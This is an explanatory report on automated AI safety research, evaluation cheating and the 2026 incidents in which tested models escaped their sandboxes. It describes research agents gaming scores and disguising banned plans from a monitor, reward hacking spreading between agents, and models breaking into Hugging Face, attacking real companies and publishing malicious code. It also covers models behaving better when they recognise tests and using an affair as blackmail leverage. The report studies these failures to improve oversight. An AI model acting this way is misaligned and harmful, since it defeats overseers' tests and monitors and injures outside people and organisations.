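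The program combined the benchmark scores by taking their geometric mean, so an agent gained little from a method that worked on only some of the benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 43%. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the combined score is zero.

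### Ten failures

The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed in the main run for each behavior, as Chen and colleagues report it. The last column gives the size of a larger model on which they later tried a leading method.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flaw in how its work is judged | 96% | 2 times |
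| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when pressed | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7 times |
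| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2 times |

More attempts did not always mean more progress. The agents proposed 221 methods for sycophancy, more than for any other failure, but it improved least. Reward hacking reached 96% after only 44 methods.

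The agents mostly refined ideas from the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On average, a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores. Two additional runs required each idea to be new. These runs scored at least as well on the benchmarks, but in Petri's simulated conversations the new method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

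#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had already written a paper on one of the failures and had up to eight hours to devise a method. The research team then carried out the proposals and scored them the same way. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while proposals from six researchers averaged 20%.

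The comparison favored the agents, which could learn from about 150 scored attempts per failure, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any scores. The 85% average also includes only the best method from each run, while the 20% average includes every human proposal. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method on deception was only 20% ahead of the best human one.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the score when measurements are noisy, which didn't happen with the researchers' single attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied at random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 8 points above the true value on average.

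The people who proposed methods also had no chance to repair one that damaged the model. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both passed a check on the model's general abilities and improved its safety score. An agent whose method failed that check could try another.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either, but as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. The April experiment was fairer in one respect, because its two researchers could revise their work for a week. But two people tuning existing methods are a small sample of what humans can do.

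In another test, agents began with a human proposal in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups had similar scores. On problems with a clear score, human guidance may already add little beyond what the agents can find in the literature.

#### Tests the agents never saw

A method that raises a benchmark score may only have taught the model to do well on that benchmark. The researchers therefore kept one test per failure secret from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten failures.

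Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For power seeking, the withheld test used new games from a collection that the agents were already optimizing on. For prompt injection, it switched to a model that operates software tools, which is a bigger change. Petri's conversations differed even more from the benchmarks, and in them the selected methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. But when agents optimized on only one benchmark, the result did not generalize. Testers who have only one test for a behavior should expect the same problem.

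The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The largest had 14 billion weights, still far fewer than a leading model. In separate week-long runs, agents worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion weights and reduced all ten failures together, this time using Petri's scores as the target.

The safety gains came with losses in other abilities, even though all ten reported methods passed a required check on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, shows that the ability to follow instructions fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check rejected a method only if the whole range of statistical uncertainty around its score lay below the original model's range. With about 200 test prompts, a drop of up to roughly 11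 to 13 points could pass. The method for reward hacking, with its 96%, also lowered the model's mathematics score by 10 points.

Chen and colleagues explain that the check can rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but can't certify that they are unchanged. The first version of the paper said the methods preserved general capability, and the later one says they "largely" do. An outsider who learned only that a model had passed the check would not know about the losses in ability.

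### A weaker model that trains a stronger one

In the main runs, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. A developer who wants AI to help align its next model needs a weaker model to work on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the checkpoint scores 158.

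Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to improve all ten behaviors together without significantly worsening any of them. It also had to avoid making the model being trained refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to recognize tests. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

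The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but production training has to address many more problems than these ten. Sonnet 5 also optimized against Petri, which had served as the independent test in the main runs, so a high Petri score is weaker evidence here that the model would behave well in other situations. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

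The run shows that a somewhat weaker model can improve a stronger one when it has a score to work with. But the two models were only two points apart on the index, and the developer cooperated fully with Sonnet 5, including by letting it train the checkpoint dozens of times.

### Research agents that cheat

In the April experiment, agents raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways the researchers had not predicted. Because the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the student judge whether pieces of code were correct, but it ran the code and read off the result instead.

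Some agents extracted the hidden answers from the scoring system by changing their prediction for a single question, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score rose or fell. Limiting the number of submissions only solved the problem when the limit was extremely strict, because the agents used their submissions more carefully. Wen and colleagues disqualified the entries they caught, and recommend testing any method that agents discover on completely separate data.

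In the August experiment, the researchers had a model read the records of all 1,601 attempts after the runs. It found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%:

- In 26, the agent submitted an unchanged method again, hoping that random variation would give it a better score.
- In 10, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark.
- In 8, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that approved its code.

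Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None became a reported result.

The 2.4% figure covers only cheating that the monitor found, so the true rate could be higher. The monitor was Opus 4.8, the same model as the research agents, so it might share their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but acknowledges that future models may not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how well models spot this kind of cheating, cites evidence that existing tests may overrate monitors because the records they use are fairly short and cover a narrow range of tricks.

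#### Cheating that spreads

Research agents often work in teams, where a trick one agent discovers may spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit the tests, but an agent could stop and report the fault.

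In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each piece. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Catching cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that the code itself shows agents how to pass an otherwise impossible test. The second explanation would account for why rejected cheats still spread.

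Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent could see its six neighbors' unlabeled code. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, mainly when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one labeled as accepted by the check.

Agents didn't always keep cheating. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

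The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, planted the first cheat and offered no honest way to pass, so the percentages don't predict how often ordinary research teams would cheat.

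They do suggest a risk in Chen and colleagues' set-up, where agents shared code and scores through a forum and a leaderboard. Closing the forum might reduce the risk, but when the researchers tried this on sycophancy, with only one run of each kind, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%. Vaid's recommendation to accept work only after it passes hidden tests may be a better defense. Chen and colleagues already kept the test questions hidden, and their agents started each attempt in a fresh session with only a file of notes, but a repeated attempt that scored higher by chance could still look like progress on the leaderboard.

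### Work that is hard to judge

Anthropic chose problems where results can be scored, but much safety research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that automating this kind of research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment, even if no AI system attempts sabotage. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

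Before deploying a new model, a developer needs to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can measure this directly without giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the real case and combine many pieces of evidence into one conclusion.

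Combining pieces of evidence is difficult because they may share a flaw. Suppose three tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If they rest on the same mistaken assumption and always fail together, all three will miss it in 20% of cases. An assessment that assumes independence would then understate the chance of a miss by a factor of 25, even if it reports each test's error rate accurately.

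People already make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal a test to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Copies of one model share blind spots because they had the same training, and they can produce more research than anyone can read. Eventually their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

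Bowkis and colleagues argue that science's usual ability to correct its errors depends on safe feedback, while here the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous model in use. This seems right for the final decision to deploy a model, but less so for the many smaller results behind it, which other researchers can repeat on harmless models. The claim that AI errors will be harder to spot than human ones is still mostly a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are relatively easy to catch, and a different AI system might notice some that people miss.

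Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing failures that have public benchmarks. But someone still has to make a difficult judgment at an earlier stage, when deciding whether a deception test captures the kind of deception that matters. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

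#### Two papers that experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle research without a score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. For each question, the agent got six days and $3,000 in model credits, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the human authors without access to their findings.

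The agent did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed ideas similar to the human authors' but dropped them after tests on small or artificial data sets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and ended both projects with more than half of its credits unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agent usually responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

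This test covered only two questions, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have also come out since. But Opus 4.8 did so well in Chen and colleagues' experiment the same summer, where it had a score to improve and could make 150 attempts and keep the best. Without a score, it couldn't tell when its work was good enough or when to start again.

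The reviewers found the faults in these papers fairly easily, but they had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that inspectors would rarely have. Their success is therefore weak evidence against Bowkis and colleagues' fear of undetected errors. Deliberate sabotage is even harder to recognize. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that auditors mostly failed to tell corrupted safety research from sound research.

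### Research on elicitation itself

Scher and Thiergart gave capability elicitation as an example of work for automated researchers. That part of the original claim is untested, because nobody appears to have published an experiment in which such agents improved a method for recovering deliberately hidden abilities or for detecting that a model is hiding something.

Several experiments come close. Wen and colleagues describe their agents' methods as ways to elicit a strong model, but their student had not learned to hide anything. Qian and colleagues' builders wrote scaffolds that raised other models' scores, again without any concealment. *Claudini* (2026) reports that an automated research loop improved the attack algorithms that testers use to check models' safeguards. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents use an existing tool to find features inside a model, a skill auditors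 need, but the agents do not improve the tool. Chen and colleagues list better monitoring and the automatic construction of evaluations only as directions for future work.

The missing experiment looks feasible. Password-locked models already provide a score, and a small model takes little time to train. Agents could develop a method on some locked models, and researchers could then test it on others with different locks, subjects and original models. Researchers could test detection methods the same way on the collection of models with planted behaviors, if they added honest models to count false accusations. The agents shouldn't have access to the passwords or the list of planted behaviors, because earlier agents readily extracted hidden answers.

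Even a good result on artificial locks might not carry over to real concealment. Agents may find methods that exploit how researchers made the locks, just as the April agents found methods that suited their particular data.

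## Tests that the tested model recognizes or breaks

The research agents in Anthropic's experiments cheated within their own projects. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems to look for the test answers. A model can also spoil a test by recognizing it and behaving better than it would elsewhere.

### The Hugging Face incident

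OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which an agent has to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden string of text. To measure the most they could do, it used versions that refused fewer hacking requests, and it left out the safeguards that surround its released products. The agents were not supposed to access the internet or communicate with one another, but they did both. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets for AI developers, might hold solutions to the benchmark, and they broke in to get them, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21.

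Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.
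- **July 5:** After the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI's security team opened an incident. It closed some of the gaps, and the evaluations resumed.
- **July 10 to 12:** Agents got into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face, whose security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the intrusion, disclosed it publicly.
- **July 19 and 20:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and a day later it connected its own agents to the break-in.

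The victim detected the intrusion before the company running the test understood what was happening. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had refined its monitoring methods with this incident in mind before making it.

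The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the hidden text by cheating, but they had read that the benchmark also checks whether a model exploited the intended flaw. They kept looking for genuine solutions for days, although OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for this.

### Incidents with other causes

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September. The models didn't have to break out, because a configuration error had left the exercises, which an outside partner had built, connected to the internet. Claude had been told in its prompts that it had no internet access. In seven runs, Claude models attacked real systems. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a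 malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

A third kind of problem arose when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. AISI normally did this in hacking tests at the time but has since stopped. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

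Proper isolation would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. In OpenAI's case, the agents were isolated but found previously unknown flaws in the isolation. A tester can fix a configuration error with a checklist, but containing a model that is good at finding new flaws requires defenses that improve as the models do.

AI helped establish how widespread the problem was. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. No human team could have read that many transcripts, but the conclusion depends on one Claude model recognizing misconduct by another.

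When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the incidents, those that read transcripts afterward missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the events as unreal. Monitors that can block an action while the model is working reliably caught such behavior.

### What cheating does to a score

A hacking score is supposed to measure how often a model can solve a certain kind of problem. If the model can look for the answers, the score also depends on how well it searches and how often the testers notice that it did.

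Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems properly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. The testers could count the cheats as successes and report 70%, or count them as failures and report 50%. They could also drop those 20 problems and report 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Any of these figures could be wrong, because nobody knows how many of the 20 problems the model could have solved without cheating. Its real ability could be anywhere between 50% and 70%.

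This uncertainty is largest for the hardest problems. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in. They also matter most for estimating an upper limit on what a model can do.

Cheating is common even when it has no consequences outside the test. UK AISI built an AI monitor to look for cheating in hacking evaluations and found that every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, which suggests that training matters more. When asked about their attempts, models described them as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning.

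AISI's staff therefore also check transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and to their knowledge no successful cheat has inflated a published result. Checking by hand takes time that testers often don't have. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate a whole evaluation. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

A test can provide useful evidence even when its score is spoiled. The ExploitGym agents showed they could break into real, defended systems without access to the source code, which is more worrying than a high benchmark score. An inspector checking whether a model exceeds a limit on hacking ability could rely on the incident instead of the score. But a model staying inside its test environment is only weak evidence that it couldn't leave.

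### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. The easiest way to measure it is to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions the possibility. In one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested, or whether it acted differently as a result.

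Counting such remarks can also miss many cases, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Anthropic therefore also looks inside the model. An AI investigator with tools for reading internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of its transcripts. The figures for earlier models are lower: 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema). These figures depend on the judgment of two AI systems, and they don't show whether the choice would have been better or worse without that awareness.

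To find that out, testers have to change what the model believes and see whether its behavior changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The task gave the model a chance to cheat, and some versions of the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior.

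| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The added line barely changed the older model's behavior, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often with it as without it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The line is also unusually blunt, and the model could have taken it as a hint about what the user wanted. Still, the comparison isolates an effect that the other two measures can't show. It also suggests that 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, since the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

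### Why tests of conduct suffer more

A model that recognizes a test of ability still needs the ability to do well. Recognition spoils such a test mainly if the model deliberately underperforms or looks for the answer key. A partial remedy for underperformance is to train the model on a correct demonstration, which restored the hidden ability in the UK sandbagging exercise.

A test of what a model tends to do has no such remedy. Suppose testers want to know whether a model would delete a rival's files when nobody is watching. If the model recognizes the test and leaves the files alone, the testers learn only how it behaves when it thinks somebody is watching. They can't train it on demonstrations of its real tendencies, because they don't know what those are, and training it to behave well would change the tendency they wanted to measure.

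In UK AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

Mythos 5.2 has the same problem, despite better test results. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to leave its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its output also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

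A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of runs in which the model takes the situation for a test. Let t be how often it misbehaves in those runs, and d how often it misbehaves in the rest. The testers measure

m = a × t + (1 − a) × d.

In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, so t is zero and d = m / (1 − a). If Mythos 5.2 recognized half of the scenarios, its measured 3.1% would correspond to 6.2% in situations it believed were real. If it recognized 90%, the figure would be 31%, not far below Mythos 5's measured rate. These values of a are invented, and the true effect may be close to zero. But without estimates of both a and t, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests.

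After the AISI incident, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer, and AISI, the tester, disagree on whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

#### Calling a real situation a test

In the real incidents, models appeared to make the opposite mistake. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever allowed it to continue.

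Anthropic tested this by restarting the model partway through the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system.

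Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found something similar in replications of the AISI incident. The model often attacked people in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning.

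When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a bad result is more informative than a good one. If it attacks someone in a simulated exercise after noting that the exercise is simulated, the note doesn't fully excuse the attack, since models have written the same thing while attacking real targets. Good behavior after such a note is much weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test.

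### Using AI to make tests look real

Many tests are easy to recognize because they contain a convenient temptation, a company with an invented name, or files that nobody would keep in a real office. AI can help testers remove such clues, and Petri 2.0 includes measures for this. Testers usually score a rewritten test by whether models mention being tested less often. But a drop could also mean that models still recognize the test without mentioning it, so testers should also check the models' internal activity and behavior.

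AI can run experiments to find out which clues matter. Thomson built Prism, a set of agents that study the test instead of the model. One agent forms a hypothesis about a feature of the test, such as a sentence in the prompt. A second suggests small changes to that feature, a third runs the different versions, and a fourth compares the model's behavior across them. The first agent then decides what to try next.

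The published example used an older model, GPT-4.1, in a well-known scenario. The model plays a company's email assistant and receives information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Prism removed instructions that encourage the model to work independently. To separate the effect of their content from the effect of a shorter prompt, it also tested a version with neutral sentences of the same length in their place.

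Removing the instructions didn't make the model less likely to use the affair as leverage. In an early round, the model did so in all 25 transcripts checked with the instructions and all 25 checked without them. But the share with direct threats fell from 80% to 56% when the instructions were removed, which suggested that the model was switching to indirect pressure, such as asking a trusted colleague to blackmail the victim. The test's own scorers count blackmail only if the model mentions the leverage in an email to the victim. A developer who removed the instructions could therefore see a lower score and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

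Prism found a flaw in the scoring here rather than a clue that gave the test away. The same method should work for clues, by changing one suspected giveaway and checking whether the model behaves differently. But it can only work if the model's behavior varies. Claude Opus 4.6 did not use the affair as leverage in any version, so the comparison couldn't show whether it behaved well on principle or because it recognized a famous scenario. The method is least informative for models that always behave well, which is where an inspector would most want to distinguish these two explanations.

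### Will these gains last?

A rewriting tool can remove only the clues that it, or the people using it, can find. If the next model detects subtler ones, such as a slight regularity in the phrasing of AI-written emails, the rewritten tests will become recognizable again. A verifier with an older model than the one under test is at a disadvantage, because its tool may be unable to detect the clues in its own scenarios.

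Training on scenarios similar to the tests makes a model more likely to recognize them. Anthropic found that one set of artificial temptations used to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled material in the model's training. Over the later stages of training, the share of these tests in which the model voiced suspicion rose from 20% to 80%. Keeping some tests secret from developers would help, though a secret test can still look artificial.

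Models' behavior can also change suddenly. According to peralice, telling models about a test did not clearly change their cheating until Fable 5.2, which appeared four days after an essay reported no clear change. A realism measure that worked on the previous model may therefore need retesting on each new one. Retesting is at least quick, because scenarios are text and software.

Writing better test scenarios can't remove the conflict between making a test realistic and protecting outsiders. The most convincing way to test whether a model would harm people on the internet is to give it access to the real internet. AISI did roughly this, and real people suffered the consequences. Isolating the model protects outsiders but removes live websites, strangers who reply and other signs that the setting is real. A tester could replay recorded material or simulate the replies, but a more capable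 model is more likely to notice when the simulation doesn't respond as the world would.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the replications, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It had not found misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits, partly because it had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such an exercise.

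Another approach is to make recognition matter less. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training for this worked perfectly, a test would remain valid even if the model always recognized it. The benchmark line in peralice's experiment is a simple check on this, and a developer could report how much the line changes each new model's behavior. Fable 5.2's drop from 34% to 7% suggests that the training has not worked yet, at least for that kind of cheating.

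### Evaluators' own view

Professional AI testers don't think they are keeping up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testing groups, and usage limits prevent large evaluations. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models cheat more and are learning to tell when they are being evaluated.

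Harder tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a tougher hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have to bid against governments such as Russia's and North Korea's.

AI can relieve only some of these pressures. It can save staff time by writing scenarios and reading transcripts, but an automated auditor that runs thousands of conversations needs more access to the model than a human tester does. Chan pointed out that companies let outsiders test their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Chan attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this arrangement.

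Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that outside tests should start during training, since a misaligned model could do harm even then, or later in the developer's internal evaluations. The Hugging Face incident supports this. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule requiring outside tests only before public release would not have covered it.

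## Limits on data center bandwidth and the pace of research

A rule requiring outside tests during training would help only if inspectors knew which data centers were training a model. The same chips can also serve finished models to users, and a state hiding a training run could claim that its chips were doing only that. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could check such a claim by limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, the amount of data they can exchange per second, so that the groups could serve a model but not train one together.

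Testers can rewrite a prompt or a scenario in an afternoon, but a bandwidth limit would need special equipment in every data center. The limit also depends on a gap between the bandwidth needs of training and serving, which research is narrowing.

### How the limit would work

A large training run uses thousands of chips, commonly arranged in groups that each hold a copy of the model and process different text. At every step, each group calculates a small correction to every weight, and the groups average their corrections before the next step. For a model with hundreds of billions of weights, each group has to send and receive hundreds of gigabytes every few seconds.

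Serving a model takes far less bandwidth than training one, because each group of chips only receives and outputs text, and the groups don't need to exchange data with one another.

Scher and Thiergart would divide a data center into pods of 128 chips. Chips in the same pod could exchange data at full speed, 400 gigabits per second or more. A switch at the edge of the pod would normally let through only about 1 megabit per second, much less than an ordinary home internet connection. Inspectors would check the switches in person and with security cameras, without seeing the model's weights, the code or the users' data. They might also enclose each pod in metal to block radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training.

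### The numbers for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart base their example on Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model whose training Meta described in detail. It has 405 billion weights, and each correction takes up two bytes, so a full set is about 810 gigabytes. A training step took 6.2 seconds. Each pod would therefore have to send, and also receive,

405 billion × 2 bytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s.

For serving, they start from a reported speed of 5,000 tokens per second on 16 chips when the model is reading a prompt. A pod of 128 chips would read 40,000. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. With eight bits to a byte, the pod has to receive

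40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second, or 85 KB/s.

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth, but researchers have found two ways to reduce this. Pods can take many steps on their own before exchanging corrections, and they can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart assume that each method cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 100, or 10,000 together.

| What a pod exchanges | Data per second |
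|---|---|
| Training, standard method | 131 GB each way |
| Training, with both savings | 13.1 MB each way |
| Suggested limit (1 Mb/s) | 125 KB each way |
| Serving, when reading prompts | 85 KB in |
| Serving, when writing answers | 17 KB out |

With both savings, training still needs about 105 times as much bandwidth as the suggested limit allows. A compressed set of corrections would take 18 hours to leave the pod, while the 100 training steps between exchanges take about ten minutes. The run would therefore take roughly a hundred times as long, which is the slowdown Scher and Thiergart are aiming for.

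Lowering the limit to the 85 KB/s that serving needs would increase the margin only from 105 to about 154. Compressing the text would do more. Scher and Thiergart think a token could probably fit into less than one bit, since most text is predictable. At one bit per token, a pod would need 5 KB/s for reading prompts, and a limit at that rate would give a margin of about 2,600. Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data would also help, because a training pod has to send as much as it receives. A limit of 17 KB/s on outgoing data would give a margin of about 770 even without compression.

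The limit can't apply all the time, because loading Llama's weights into a pod at 125 KB/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use that time to exchange corrections. But loading a model requires only incoming data, so inspectors could still limit outgoing data during that time.

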